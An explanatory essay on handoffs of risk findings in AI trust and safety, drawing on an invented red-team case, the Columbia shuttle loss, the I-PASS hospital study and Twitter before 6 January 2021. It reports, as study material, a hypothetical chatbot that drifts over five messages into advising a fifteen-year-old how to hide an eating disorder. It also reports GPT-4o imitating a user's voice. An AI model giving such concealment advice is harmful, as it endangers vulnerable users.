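# How Risk Findings Pass Between Policy Writers, Red Teams and Enforcement in AI Trust and Safety

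## Who writes the rules, who tests them and who enforces them

Trust and safety is the work of protecting people from harm that comes through a technology product, even when the product works as its makers intended. *Fighting the Forever War*, a draft textbook for a Stanford course by Alex Stamos (formerly Facebook's chief security officer), Grossman and Pfefferkorn, uses that condition to distinguish the field from information security. A hacker who breaks into a company's database makes the system misbehave, whereas a fraudster who cheats someone out of their savings through a messaging service uses the service correctly. The field developed around sites where users post things for each other, and companies that run AI chatbots and image generators now employ teams under the same name.

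Much of the work starts with a finding, which is evidence that a system can cause, or is causing, a particular harm. The person who makes a finding can seldom fix the fault, so the finding and the responsibility for acting on it have to pass to someone else. This transfer is called a handoff. Hospitals and space agencies have studied their handoffs for decades. In a large AI company, a finding may need half a dozen handoffs before anything changes for users.

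### The functions and what each produces

*Key Elements of a Trust & Safety Team*, part of the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA) curriculum for newcomers, starts with two groups: policy staff, who set the rules, and enforcement staff, who find breaches and act on them. Most other roles support one or both. At a very small company, one employee may do everything, and the decisions may go unrecorded.

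The rules usually exist in two versions. According to TSPA's *Policy Development*, a company publishes a readable outline of what users may do (for an AI product, the usage policy) and keeps a much longer internal document, the enforcement guidance, which reviewers use to decide particular cases. Companies have mostly kept this guidance private, partly because it changes often and partly because it would help people who want to evade a rule.

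TSPA's *Key Functions and Roles* gives a longer list of jobs, which TSPA does not present as complete. The list omits red teams, which matter a great deal at AI companies. Red teams deliberately try to make a system behave harmfully so that they can find its faults early.

| Function | What its people do | What they hand on |
|---|---|---|
| Product policy | Write the rules for a product and advise the teams that build it | Usage policy, enforcement guidance, launch advice |
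| Red teaming | Try to provoke harmful behaviour | A test report with prompts, answers and a risk rating |
| Threat intelligence | Investigate the people and groups who misuse a product, and their methods | Written briefs, and signals that software can search for |
| Detection engineering | Build the software that finds breaches | Review tools and classifiers (models that sort text or images by whether they break a rule) |
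| Human review | Judge flagged cases, user reports and appeals | A decision on an answer or an account, or an escalation to someone with more authority or expertise |
| Legal and law enforcement response | Advise on legal risk and deal with the police | Legal advice, and reports to the authorities |
| Public policy | Deal with governments and outside groups | Advice on regional law and politics |
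| Product management | Plan the work and see it through across the other teams | Priorities, requirements and dates |

These roles overlap more than a table suggests. Investigators, for example, also draft policy proposals and refer cases to the police, according to TSPA's *Teams and Roles*. OpenAI's *Technical Abuse Investigator*, a 2026 job listing, states that its investigators produce briefs, recommendations and escalation summaries, and that their work should help other teams write policy and build safeguards. A job listing is better evidence of what a company wants from a role than of what people in that role do day to day.

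### When the company's own model writes the content

A social network moderates posts that its users write. An AI company's own model writes one side of every conversation, so the company needs rules for how the model should respond to prohibited requests as well as rules for its users. Moderation alone can't enforce the model's rules. The company also has to build them into the model's training examples and pre-release tests.

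OpenAI divides policy writing between two teams. The job listing *Product Policy Biosecurity Policy Manager* describes a Product Policy team that governs how people use the company's services and turns the risk of misuse into launch guidance, enforcement standards and procedures for reviewers. According to the listing, the manager works with ten other groups. *Model Policy Manager* describes a Model Policy team that produces classification schemes for the model's training data, evaluations and monitoring systems. A third team, Integrity, builds the controls and review workflows that put policy into effect, according to *Product Manager, Sensitive Deployments*.

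Some findings at AI companies have no counterpart on a social network. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) reports that testers of GPT-4o, a model that could hold spoken conversations, found it answering in an imitation of the user's voice. Nobody had broken a rule or attacked the system, but it was plainly not working as its makers intended, so the case does not fit neatly on either side of Stamos's line. OpenAI added a safeguard and an evaluation that detects departures from the preset voices.

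### An invented finding, step by step

In a hypothetical example, a company will release a new version of its chatbot in three weeks. An outside tester poses as a fifteen-year-old girl who is writing a story about a character with an eating disorder. By the fifth message, the conversation is no longer about the story, and the chatbot is advising the user herself on how to hide the illness from her mother. The tester repeats the conversation ten times and gets this result in six.

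An outside tester has to write down what she finds. OpenAI usually asks its testers for the prompts and the model's replies, a category, a risk level on a fixed scale and the reasoning behind that level (Ahmad and colleagues). If she pastes in only the last reply, she leaves out the most important evidence, which is how the conversation got there. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve systems for reporting AI faults and incidents. Developers told the researchers that to repair a fault they need to know the model, its version, the user's location and the channel of access, such as a website or another firm's app. Most of the systems asked only for the model's name, or left the rest to free text. A company's own staff can presumably recover such details more easily than an outside tester can.

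She rates the finding high. TSPA's *Policy Models* lists probability, severity and reach among the factors in a product's risk level. These factors conflict here, because the harm to one girl could be grave but few users will ever have this conversation. Academic researchers whom Longpre and colleagues consulted said that a severity rating has to distinguish harm to individuals from harm to society. The analyst who sorts the week's notes is thinking about the whole user base. He files hers with thirty others under "self-harm, fictional framing" and rates the batch medium. He isn't being careless. The tracker has a field for the rating but not for her reasons, which were the stated age and the six results in ten.

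Ahmad and colleagues say that a key challenge after any red-teaming campaign is working out whether an existing policy covers a finding. If none does, staff must either write one or change how they want the model to behave. The invented company forbids "encouraging self-harm", which may or may not cover helping someone conceal an illness. The product policy manager sees a fault in the model, which would make it a job for model policy, but her counterpart there sees a gap in the usage policy. The finding has no owner for nine days. OpenAI seems to expect this kind of trouble, since it asks for someone who will "clarify ownership" and can "drive decisions across teams without formal authority" in its listing for *Senior Operations Analyst, User Safety & Risk Operations*.

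The product policy team eventually takes on the finding twelve days before launch. Nobody set a separate deadline for it, so the launch date is its deadline. The finding could stop the launch only if the company had made it a launch-blocking test, meaning a test whose failure halts a release unless a named decision-maker overrides it. The company didn't do that, so the product will ship on schedule whatever rule the policy manager writes.

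The next steps roughly follow the sequence in Integrity Institute's *Best Practices for Developing & Launching Content Policies for your Platform*: research, agreement from other teams, training for moderators, training for machine-learning models, launch, then quality assurance. The manager adds a sentence to the usage policy against helping anyone conceal an eating disorder, but reviewers need far more detail to apply it. TSPA gives the example of a ban on nudity, which raises questions about body paint, sculpture and breastfeeding. The eating disorder rule raises questions about the novelist, the parent who asks what signs to look for, and the adult in recovery who would rather not discuss meals with colleagues. If the rule is too wide, the chatbot refuses the parent, but if it is too narrow, the girl can get around it by rephrasing. Every added example makes decisions more consistent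 but also makes the guidance harder to learn and maintain. Short of time, the manager writes only four examples, all of them single messages, so they leave out the drift across five messages that the tester's note was written to report.

The engineers work from the guidance because nobody sent them the note. Their classifier reads one message at a time. It catches blunt requests well but lets through the tester's fifth message, which on its own looks like a question about family dinners. TSPA describes automated systems as fast but typically unable to make contextual judgements, which is why policy for machines tends to be simpler than policy for people. Language models have eased that limit. OpenAI, for example, used GPT-4 as a classifier to check how its image generator DALL-E 3 handled forbidden requests. But a classifier can use only the context that engineers give it. The invented company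 will also retrain the chatbot, but not until the next version, so the classifier is the main safeguard for some months.

Doubtful cases go to human reviewers. Microsoft states in *Reviewer training* that it teaches its reviewers the rationale for each policy and periodically checks their decisions for consistency. The invented company's reviewers work for an outside vendor. They receive the four examples without the rationale, and their screens show the flagged message without the conversation before it. One of them suspects that the rule is missing something but has no way to investigate.

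In their textbook, Stamos and colleagues also invent a case, in which that moment goes better. A manager who checks moderators' work at a video app notices odd, similar videos of children from a dozen accounts, but lacks the data access to connect them. The manager sends a ticket to the investigations team. An investigator traces the accounts to one phone and gets permission to read the messages, and a company lawyer reports the case to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children and to the FBI. The suspicion was followed up because the manager knew where to send it and the investigator was able to look into it. Stamos and colleagues say this is how the process works in theory, and that in practice it has failed at many points.

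Somebody then has to check the fix. An engineer reruns the tester's original prompts, gets ten refusals and closes the ticket. That proves little if the engineers built the fix around those same prompts. The tester is the person most likely to see that this fix misses the problem, but her contract ended on day ten. OpenAI used a more demanding method for DALL-E 3. Staff took red teamers' prompts as seeds, had GPT-4 write many more, and kept the result as an automated test they could rerun. Repeating tests matters because, as Ahmad and colleagues warn, models and products keep changing after a test, and an old finding may understate the risk or no longer apply. A pre-release version may also lack the monitoring and account enforcement of the public one, but a test of the public version comes after users already have it.

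### One safety team or many

The nine days without an owner were partly due to organisational structure. TSPA's *Approaches to Trust & Safety* distinguishes two structures. A centralised company has one trust-and-safety team, under one head, that writes policy, enforces it and advises product teams. A dispersed company places safety staff in each business unit, where they report to that unit's head.

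Centralising makes decisions more consistent across products and makes one person answerable for the result, often someone with a say at executive level. In the invented company, such a person could have settled the dispute over ownership in an afternoon. But a central safety team is further from the product teams, which may come to see it as a cost and an obstacle and stop inviting it to the meetings where they plan new services. Dispersed staff work alongside the product team during development, so they might have heard about the tester's conversation the same day. However, they also report to the person whose launch is at stake, which gives them a reason to play it down. A fix in one unit may also never reach another. TSPA gives the example of review teams for different services that reach contradictory decisions because they don't talk to each other.

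Most large technology companies have centralised trust and safety, according to TSPA, though hybrids exist. Handoffs remain because the company still has to divide the team somehow. Dividing it by job (policy, engineering, operations) leaves nearly every handoff in the invented case in place. Dividing it by product shortens the chain within each product but creates gaps between products. A company can also divide the team by type of abuse, with one group for child safety and another for spam, while a single policy team writes for all of them. A self-harm group would probably have owned the tester's finding from the first day. Anthropic has gone further and put policy, testing and enforcement into one team.

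According to TSPA, it also matters who the head of trust and safety reports to. Reporting to the chief executive signals that the work is a priority. Under a chief operating officer, safety may lose when it conflicts with revenue, and under the chief lawyer it may lean towards compliance and have little influence on new products. Stamos recalls that at Facebook in 2017, the policy and legal teams and most of the safety teams reported to Sheryl Sandberg, the chief operating officer, while the real power below Mark Zuckerberg lay with product executives, who chose what to ship and how to measure success. This is the view of one former executive who had clashed with Sandberg, but it suggests that an organisation chart may not show who holds power.

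For any real finding, an investigator would want to establish what the company knew and who there knew it. They would also ask whose job it was to act and what had reached that person by the time it mattered, which might be the full conversation or only a line in a tracker marked "medium". Finally, they would ask who could have decided otherwise, by changing the rule, delaying the launch, closing the account or calling the police. Unlike readers of an invented case, outsiders looking into a real one have to piece the answers together from company statements, court filings and what former staff told reporters, and those accounts often conflict.

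## What spaceflight and hospitals show about handoffs

Investigators could answer nearly all of those questions about the space shuttle Columbia because they had the control-room logs, e-mails and tapes of the meetings. Columbia lifted off on 16 January 2003 and broke apart while returning on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) traced the loss to a piece of insulating foam that came off the fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing, and concluded that NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam did. NASA staff noticed the strike the day after launch, fifteen days before the shuttle broke apart, and e-mailed a video clip of it to hundreds of colleagues.

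### Three requests for a photograph

Foam had come off shuttle fuel tanks since the first flight in 1981, although the design requirements forbade it. The Board found that with each safe landing, engineers and managers became more willing to treat foam loss as a repair issue. NASA called such problems "in-family", meaning that staff had seen them before and believed they understood them. In October 2002, two flights before Columbia's last, a piece of foam about a foot long came off and damaged part of a booster. NASA's photo analysts recommended classing this as an In-Flight Anomaly. Under that label, a particular part of NASA would have had to fix the problem or prove it harmless before the next launch, so the label worked much like a launch-blocking test. Managers declined to apply it, although NASA had applied it to every earlier known foam loss from that spot. They instead gave the tank's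 engineers a deadline, which later slipped until after Columbia's planned return.

The Board's day-by-day account of the flight, reproduced by Spaceflight Now, lists three separate requests for pictures of the wing. The photo analysts made one on 17 January because no launch camera had a clear view of the impact and the US military could photograph the shuttle in orbit. Their chairman, Bob Page, took it to Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager who knew the military procedure. Meanwhile, engineers from NASA and its contractors formed a Debris Assessment Team to estimate the damage. On 21 January, Bob White, a manager at a contractor, told NASA manager Lambert Austin about his engineers' worries and asked what it would take to get images. The same day, the whole assessment team agreed that it needed images and assigned its co-chairman, Rodney Rocha, to request them formally.

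Such a request should have gone to the Mission Evaluation Room, where engineers supported the flight, then to the Mission Management Team, which made the decisions, and then to Mission Control. But managers from the evaluation room and the management team had taken little part in the engineers' work, so Rocha wrote to a manager in his own engineering directorate. The Board thought this route helped lead shuttle managers to see the request as something engineers wanted rather than something the flight needed.

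Hale and Austin had telephoned military contacts, and on the morning of 22 January US Strategic Command began looking for suitable equipment. Austin told Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team. According to the Board's reconstruction, Ham then tried to find out who had a "requirement" for images. She asked four managers, who all said they had not requested any and knew of no official request. She did not ask the Debris Assessment Team. At 8:30 a.m., within ninety minutes of the request, a NASA liaison officer told the military to stop. Ham has said publicly that she did not know the team wanted images.

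According to notes the Board obtained, she also argued that "even if we saw something, we couldn't do anything about it", and she worried that turning the shuttle for the cameras would interrupt experiments. The Board disagreed that nothing could be done, and described a rescue and a repair that might have saved the crew. It found no evidence that anyone had asked how good the images would be or how hard they would be to get. Nobody in the flight's chain of command had the security clearance to know what the military's cameras could do.

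When the refusal reached the team, members took it as the answer to Rocha's request, though it was partly an answer to Hale's telephone call. A contractor's manager had told the team's other co-chair that NASA would seek images only for a "mandatory need". When the Board asked what that meant, most of the engineers shrugged. They wanted pictures to find out whether the damage was dangerous, but had to show that it was dangerous to get them. Rocha wrote an e-mail that called the refusal "bordering on irresponsible", printed it and showed it to a colleague, but never sent it. He told the Board he had not wanted to jump the chain of command.

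### From forty minutes to three

Without images, the engineers used a model called Crater, which predicts how deep debris will cut into the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles. Other engineers had calibrated it with pieces of about three cubic inches, but the foam was about 400 times larger (the team believed 640 times). Crater predicted a cut deeper than the tile's thickness, which could have meant a burn-through on re-entry. The team partly discounted this warning before any manager saw the work, because Crater had overestimated the damage from small debris and did not include the tile's denser lower layer.

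On 24 January the team briefed Don McCormack, who managed the Mission Evaluation Room, and an overflow crowd of engineers. The team concluded that its analysis showed no threat to the flight, but stressed that nobody knew where the foam had hit and that Crater was far outside its tested range. The slides made these caveats hard to see. The Board printed a critique of one slide by Edward Tufte of Yale, an expert on presenting information. The slide's title, "Review Of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration", sounds reassuring, and only the last line disclosed that the foam measured 1,920 cubic inches, compared with 3 in the tests. Tufte suggested a title saying that the test data showed the models to be irrelevant. In *PowerPoint does rocket science and better techniques for technical reports*, he writes that a later review group, in 2005, shared the Board's view that engineers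 should write technical reports instead of slides.

The briefing was cut to forty minutes to fit the schedule. An hour after it began, McCormack summarised it for the Mission Management Team in about three minutes, without the charts. He said there was "a lot of uncertainty" about the foam's size and the place and angle of impact. But he left out how far the team had gone beyond Crater's intended use, and nobody asked a technical question. The official minutes of the meeting did not mention the foam at all.

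Engineers also shared bad news less widely than good news. One engineer at NASA's Langley centre simulated landings with two flat tyres, in case the strike had damaged the landing gear. He sent his worst results only to his own management and a few colleagues in Houston, but sent the favourable ones to a wider group. NASA's safety staff, who might have pressed the question, mostly accepted the analysis. The agency's most senior safety official heard about the possible request for images and deferred to the shuttle managers.

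### Information that nobody hides

Diane Vaughan, a sociologist, had described much of this in a 1996 book about an earlier accident, the breakup of the shuttle Challenger shortly after launch in 1986. As Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts, engineers at the company that built the boosters had advised against launching below 53°F. Their managers, under pressure from NASA, overruled them on a morning when it was 36°F. Vaughan looked beyond individual recklessness, and one of her explanations is "structural secrecy". Psych Safety's *The Challenger Launch Decision*, a summary of her book, defines it as the way the division of labour, segmented information and barriers between groups prevented anyone from assembling the whole picture.

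Information can be lost in handoffs without anyone concealing it. Each specialist sees only part of the work, and the Board observed that information generally gets "rolled-up", abbreviated and simplified as it rises. On Columbia's flight, managers relied on a tile expert who told them that any damage would be a maintenance matter. He was not an expert on the carbon panels along the wing's leading edge, which the foam may have struck, and neither he nor the managers drew that distinction carefully.

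Vaughan largely wrote the eighth chapter of the Board's report, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), so the report is not independent support for her theory. The logs and transcripts are better evidence, because staff made them before anyone knew how the flight would end. But boards investigate disasters, and nobody counts the requests that managers drop before a safe landing. Columbia therefore shows how a warning can get lost, but not how often that happens or how many warnings deserve to be dropped.

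Ron Westrum, who studied safety in aviation and healthcare, put more weight on how an organisation treats the person who brings bad news. IT Revolution's *Westrum’s organizational model in tech orgs* dates his typology of organisations to 1988. In the pathological type, people hoard or distort information to protect themselves. In the bureaucratic type, departments guard their territory and follow their own rules. In the generative type, people put the mission ahead of protecting themselves or their department. Geraghty's *Westrum’s Organisational Cultural Typologies* reproduces the full table. Across the three types, in that order, messengers are "shot", neglected or trained, and failure leads to scapegoating, justice or inquiry.

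NASA's handling of the images looks mostly bureaucratic. The day after the cancellation, a NASA liaison officer thanked Strategic Command for its quick response and asked it to make sure future requests came through official channels. But the Debris Assessment Team told the Board that people who raised contrary views risked ridicule from peers and managers, which is closer to the pathological type. One label will seldom fit a whole organisation. Westrum also thought the link between culture and safety needed more research to be definitive.

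His account of good information is easier to apply. DORA's *Generative organizational culture* summarizes it as information that answers the receiver's questions, arrives in time and comes in a form the receiver can use. The team's briefing told managers what the analysis had found, but how far to trust it was explained only at the bottom of a slide they never saw in the meeting. If Vaughan is right, a welcoming culture alone can't fix that, because managers can't welcome a message that was lost two levels below them.

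### The I-PASS study

Hospitals have tried to fix the handoff itself and have measured the results. Residents, who are doctors in training, hand their patients to each other at every change of shift and often leave out something important. *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (Starmer et al., 2014, *New England Journal of Medicine*) describes a program that trained residents to cover five elements, abbreviated I-PASS, for every patient, on paper and aloud. The outgoing resident gives the illness severity, a patient summary, an action list of what remains to be done, and situation awareness and contingency plans, which cover what might go wrong and how to respond. The incoming resident then restates it all so that the outgoing resident can correct mistakes, a step called synthesis by receiver.

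Nine paediatric training programmes in the United States and Canada took part. Each hospital collected data for six months, spent six months introducing the handoff programme, and then collected data for another six months at the same time of year as the first six. Besides the mnemonic, the programme included a two-hour workshop, an hour of role play and a computer module for residents. Senior doctors learned to observe handoffs and give feedback, and the hospitals put up posters. Nurses searched the records of 10,740 admissions for errors. Two physicians then classified each incident without knowing whether it came from before or after the change.

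Medical errors fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Preventable adverse events, in which an error harmed a patient, fell by 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3 per 100 admissions. Spoken handoffs took 2.4 minutes per patient before and 2.5 minutes afterwards, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

All nine hospitals adopted the programme, so the study had no control group and can't fully separate the programme's effect from other changes on the wards over the same period, such as new staff or another safety drive. Starmer and colleagues acknowledge this but think the programme is the most likely cause. Handoffs improved at the same time as safety, and unpreventable harms stayed about level, as expected if the change came from fewer mistakes. The hospitals also started in three waves, which makes a single outside event a less plausible explanation.

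The results for individual hospitals give more reason for caution. Handoffs improved at all nine, but errors fell significantly at only six and rose slightly at two. Two hospitals that began with more than 50 errors per 100 admissions account for nearly two-thirds of the total drop in the number of errors, and unusually high rates often fall without any intervention. Medication errors, the largest category, barely changed. Because the hospitals introduced all the changes together, nobody can tell how much the receiver's restatement contributed.

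Later projects have found it easier to improve handoffs than to show that patients benefit. Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, examined 705 electronic handoffs. Eight of nine elements were still better after eighteen months, but readmissions and several complications did not change significantly. An audit in Sudan, *Implementation of the I-PASS Handover Framework in an Internal Medicine Unit*, found that every element improved despite supply shortages and fragmented information systems. Getting staff to keep following the format is harder. *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff* calls this the most evident limitation, and cites a 2016 project in which a structured electronic form raised trainees' compliance from 73% to 96%. *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital*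 leaves open whether more experienced physicians will keep using the method.

### From the ward to the red team

I-PASS requires reading information back to the sender and going through it in the same order every time, but other dangerous workplaces manage without either practice. Patterson, Roth and colleagues (2004), in *Handoff strategies in settings with high consequences for failure*, re-examined field notes from NASA's mission control, two Canadian nuclear plants, an American railway dispatch centre and Toronto's ambulance dispatch centre. They looked for 21 handoff strategies and found all but these two.

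This is weak evidence against I-PASS. Patterson and colleagues did not test whether any strategy worked, and the observers had taken their notes for other purposes. The four workplaces also had other ways to catch mistakes. People handed over face to face and questioned each other, often with the same live displays in view. At mission control, colleagues listened in on the audio system and the outgoing controller stayed for an hour. Controllers there asked 75 questions during 16 shift changes, and eight of these were attempts to catch an error, such as "Do you know that for sure?"

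So NASA had careful shift changes at the same Houston centre where Rocha's request failed. Handoffs between peers could fail there too. On 17 January, before anyone had analysed the strike, one shift in the Mission Evaluation Room told the next in a note that if the debris was foam, "it shouldn't be a problem". A controller taking over from another has the same training and aim, and will soon be doing the same job. The Debris Assessment Team, by contrast, was asking managers, who had a schedule to keep, for something that would take up flight time.

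A hospital shift change is like the controllers' handoff because both are between people who do the same job. A red-team finding is more like Rocha's request, since it passes from a tester who looks for faults to a policy writer who needs a workable rule, and then to engineers with a launch date. Hospitals also have handoffs between professions, such as the one Patterson and colleagues mention from an anaesthetist to a recovery nurse. Those would be a closer comparison, but the I-PASS study covered only residents handing over to residents, so its figures can't be used to predict how the method would work in a trust-and-safety team. The elements of I-PASS can still serve as a checklist for the invented chatbot case, in which a tester found the chatbot helping a girl to hide an eating disorder.

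| I-PASS element | What it would require in the invented case |
|---|---|
| Illness severity | The rating "high" with its reasons: a stated age of fifteen, and six results in ten attempts |
| Patient summary | All five messages, with the model's version |
| Action list | A person and a date for each change to the rule, the classifier and the model |
| Contingency plans | What the company will do if the fix fails a retest or is not ready by launch day |
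| Synthesis by receiver | The policy manager restates the fault, and the tester corrects the restatement |

The restatement would probably have helped most, because the tester would have seen at once that the policy manager's examples missed the drift across the conversation. But it matters who hears it. Ham gave a restatement on 24 January, when she asked McCormack whether no burn-through meant no catastrophic damage, with perhaps a tile to replace. McCormack answered, "Right." She had understood him correctly, but he was passing on other people's analysis, and his agreement could not restore what his summary had left out. A company that copies this step needs to take the restatement back to whoever made the finding, which means keeping an outside tester under contract until the guidance is written.

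Unclear ownership would also be fairly easy to fix. In all four of Patterson's workplaces, everyone could tell who was responsible at any moment, because that person sat at the desk or answered the audio system. One ambulance dispatcher called it "almost insulting" to plug in a headset before the other person had handed over. In the invented company, the finding went nine days without an owner, and nothing showed that it lacked one. A tracker that kept the sender from closing a case until a named person had accepted it would show who was responsible, roughly as the headset does.

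Neither measure deals with the difference in aims. A resident has no reason to dispute that a patient is ill and can order a test the same night, but a product manager three weeks from launch has a reason to doubt a finding, and the policy manager who believes it can't postpone the launch. The Board recommended that NASA move such decisions to an independent technical authority, funded directly by headquarters and with no responsibility for schedule or cost. The authority would decide what counted as an anomaly, and only it could grant waivers from technical standards. At an AI company, the equivalent would be someone outside the product team who could block a launch because of a finding.

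## Twitter and Facebook: rules that never reached the moderators

In the autumn of 2020, the Twitter staff who saw a danger also wrote the rules, so they could draft a rule without passing their finding to another team. The draft still needed a vice president's approval, which it did not get.

Most of the inside account comes from Anika Collier Navaroli, a former senior specialist on Twitter's safety policy team. She testified under oath to the House committee that investigated the attack on the US Capitol by supporters of President Donald Trump on 6 January 2021. The transcript, the January 6th Committee's *Deposition of J. Smith* (2022), omits her name, but footnotes in *Social Media & the January 6th Attack on the U.S. Capitol*, a draft memo by the committee's staff, identify her. The staff also had Twitter's internal documents and interviewed a second witness, whom they call J. Johnson.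 The account of Del Harvey, Twitter's vice president for trust and safety, comes only from people who disagreed with her.

### The draft on coded incitement

Navaroli's team wrote both the public Twitter Rules and the enforcement guidance for moderators. It also reviewed the hardest cases, which software, contract moderators and Twitter's own operations staff had failed to settle, but it could only recommend a decision. Harvey approved sensitive decisions, and anything involving Trump's account went on to the chief legal officer, Vijaya Gadde, and the chief executive, Jack Dorsey.

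In a televised debate on 29 September 2020, Trump told the Proud Boys, a far-right group, to "stand back and stand by". According to Navaroli, Twitter's lawyers then asked her team for a rule that would cover such language if Trump used it on Twitter. The existing rules on incitement, which the company was already revising, did not cover it. By 4 November, the day after the election, the team had drafted a rule on "coded incitement to violence". It listed phrases such as "locked and loaded", "civil war part 2" and "1776", which staff would judge in context. Only the safety policy team would apply it. Twitter would remove an offending tweet but would not give the user a strike, which counts towards suspension, because it had not published the rule and users could not know that they were breaking it.

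A colleague had a bot copy tweets containing these phrases into a spreadsheet. It found more than 500. The team normally reviewed perhaps five tweets a day, so members around the world shared the work, recording whether each tweet was a violation and why. The bot ignored context and collected some harmless tweets, but Navaroli recalled that the vast majority were violations. In one, the writer asked who was ready for the civil war, given that the Proud Boys were standing by.

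Navaroli took the spreadsheet to Harvey and told her that people would start shooting each other if the tweets stayed up. By Navaroli's account, Harvey replied that someone who was "locked and loaded" might be at home, ready to defend himself, and she did not let the team remove anything under the draft. Navaroli said she had seen no such case among the hundreds of tweets she read, but according to the staff memo, the team told Harvey that a minority of the uses could be read that way. Navaroli added that if Harvey was worried about self-defence, she could have asked for an exception, since the team wrote exceptions into its guidance all the time.

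Twitter instead adopted broader guidance on post-election protests, which folded coded language into an older rule against wishing harm on others. Its examples included "standing back and standing by" and "locked and loaded" but not phrases like "civil war part 2". The new guidance was therefore narrower than the draft but harsher, because a breach now earned a strike. The dates don't quite fit together, since the guidance is dated 5 November, while the memo puts the meeting with Harvey on the 9th and Navaroli put it around the 11th. Navaroli kept asking what to do with tweets that the draft would have covered but the guidance did not. Her manager eventually answered that Twitter had no policy on coded incitement, "full stop".

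Harvey may also not have fully understood how urgent the team considered its work. The global head of site policy would normally have put the team's case to Harvey, but Twitter had dismissed that person in the summer and had not filled the post. Navaroli's manager had been in the job for about 100 days and, according to Navaroli, had no background in policy. In written feedback that winter, Navaroli complained that leadership was confused about the project's "origin, urgency, and ultimate purpose". The lawyers had told her team to hurry, and she doubted that anyone had told Harvey this. Navaroli answered "All of the above" when an investigator asked whether Harvey had not heard the team's concerns or had disagreed with them.

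Twitter's lawyers gave the committee a timeline that is more favorable to the company. It lists the draft among Twitter's actions. According to the timeline, staff worked from 4 to 9 November to find and review coded tweets, and on 10 November Twitter introduced automated measures to detect and escalate phrases such as "civil war". Navaroli called the account of early November inaccurate, because the team had reviewed the tweets but had not been free to act on them. She knew of no automated measures, but they may still have existed, since the timeline includes at least one other project, run by a different team, that she had never heard of. She confirmed that in December Twitter kept the hashtag "civil war" out of its trending topics, a decision she had worked on.

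### From 5 to 8 January

On 19 December, Trump announced a "big protest" in Washington on 6 January and told his followers, "Be there, will be wild!" Navaroli thought that this tweet broke no rule and would probably have been allowed under her draft too. The replies alarmed her, because people said they were locked and loaded for a civil war and now had a date and a place. On 29 December, she wrote to a senior colleague on the team that dealt with extremist groups. She told him that she had been "waving a red flag" for a while and did not know what else to do.

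At a regular team meeting on 5 January, Navaroli asked again how to treat coded incitement. Her manager was away after a death in the family, so a manager based in Ireland ran the meeting. Navaroli testified that this manager repeated the self-defence argument and told the team not to take the tweets down. The staff memo, written with access to a video recording of the meeting, says the manager could tell them only that they might escalate violations if violence occurred. Navaroli also asked who would make decisions the next day. She was told that the manager in Ireland would be available until bedtime in Europe, and that after that the team should ask someone who had joined about a month earlier and, according to Navaroli, had not yet trained on the policies. She said she wanted her concern about Twitter's inaction on the record.

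When Navaroli logged on the next morning, she found that her manager had permanently suspended a user for coded incitement. The manager had used Twitter's heaviest penalty to enforce a policy that supposedly did not exist, against posts that looked to Navaroli like jokes. Navaroli asked what the threshold now was and got no clear answer. Early that afternoon, Navaroli recalled, the manager came out of a leadership meeting and told the team to stop the insurrection and find a way to suspend Trump's account. Navaroli brought up a tweet showing a toppled barricade, which called on people to come to that spot and get into the Capitol. She asked whether it broke the rules, and the manager shrugged. Navaroli said she would treat it as the threshold, and the manager nodded.

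She and two colleagues then turned their November draft into emergency guidance. Twitter's lawyers reviewed it, and in less than two hours the team had e-mailed it to moderators around the world. The moderators needed time to read it, so the policy team looked for the posts itself, which it almost never did. According to the memo, staff used only Twitter's search function, and some of the tweets they dealt with named the vice president in the hashtag #ExecuteMikePence. They could not delete tweets themselves, so they locked each user out until the user deleted the tweet. Some of the posts they found that day had been up for months.

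The rule went from draft to distribution in two hours, which is good evidence that neither the writing nor the logistics had delayed it since November. This does not show that the rule would have prevented the attack. Navaroli believed that removing the tweets in November might have changed what happened, but the memo describes people planning violence on sites Twitter did not control.

The operations team also tightened enforcement, telling its moderators to take an "aggressive approach" to a list of phrases. An account that used one could be permanently suspended if it had a recent mark against it. The list included "locked and loaded", the phrase Harvey had defended. The team judged "stand back and stand by" too ambiguous to handle automatically and sent borderline uses to specialists, much as the rejected draft would have done.

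On the evening of 6 January, Twitter locked Trump's account and, for the first time according to Navaroli, made him delete tweets. By the 8th he was back, and wrote that he would not attend his successor's inauguration. In an unfinished first assessment, the safety policy team found no violation. Someone passed this draft up to Dorsey and Gadde without telling the team. The team then considered the replies, in which users were discussing armed protests on 17 January, and recommended a permanent ban for glorifying violence. Harvey said that reasonable minds could differ and suggested waiting to see what Trump did next. Navaroli replied that they had just tried that. Harvey asked for proof of a planned second attack, the team collected it, and Twitter announced the ban that evening.

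In three days, Twitter went from forbidding its staff to use the draft to enforcing much of it worldwide and banning the president. It published an update to its rules on incitement later in January.

### What the witness saw and what others inferred

Navaroli could report what Harvey told her, but she called her explanation of Harvey's reasons a theory. In the summer of 2020, Harvey had approved detailed guidance on calls for violence around the Black Lives Matter protests. The November draft would have affected mostly Trump's supporters, and Navaroli thought that Harvey, and Twitter as a whole, feared accusations of bias against Republicans. She also believed that Trump was good for Twitter's business.

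The committee staff's memo went further, stating that Harvey "personally obstructed" the policy. Its description of a company paralysed by fear of political reprisals comes from interviews with Twitter staff, so it adds little independent evidence about Harvey's motive. The memo is also a draft, marked for discussion only. The investigators later wrote more cautiously in Just Security's *Insiders' View of the January 6th Committee's Social Media Investigation*. They had expected to find platforms protecting their profits, but found little direct evidence of this in the context of the 2020 election and considered political reasons a likelier source of resistance. They report that staff inferred a political motive in Harvey's case because "locked and loaded" appeared in only a small fraction of the collected tweets, so the self-defence argument could not explain why she blocked the whole draft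 policy. The inference is fair, though an executive can also lose confidence in a draft because of its best-known example.

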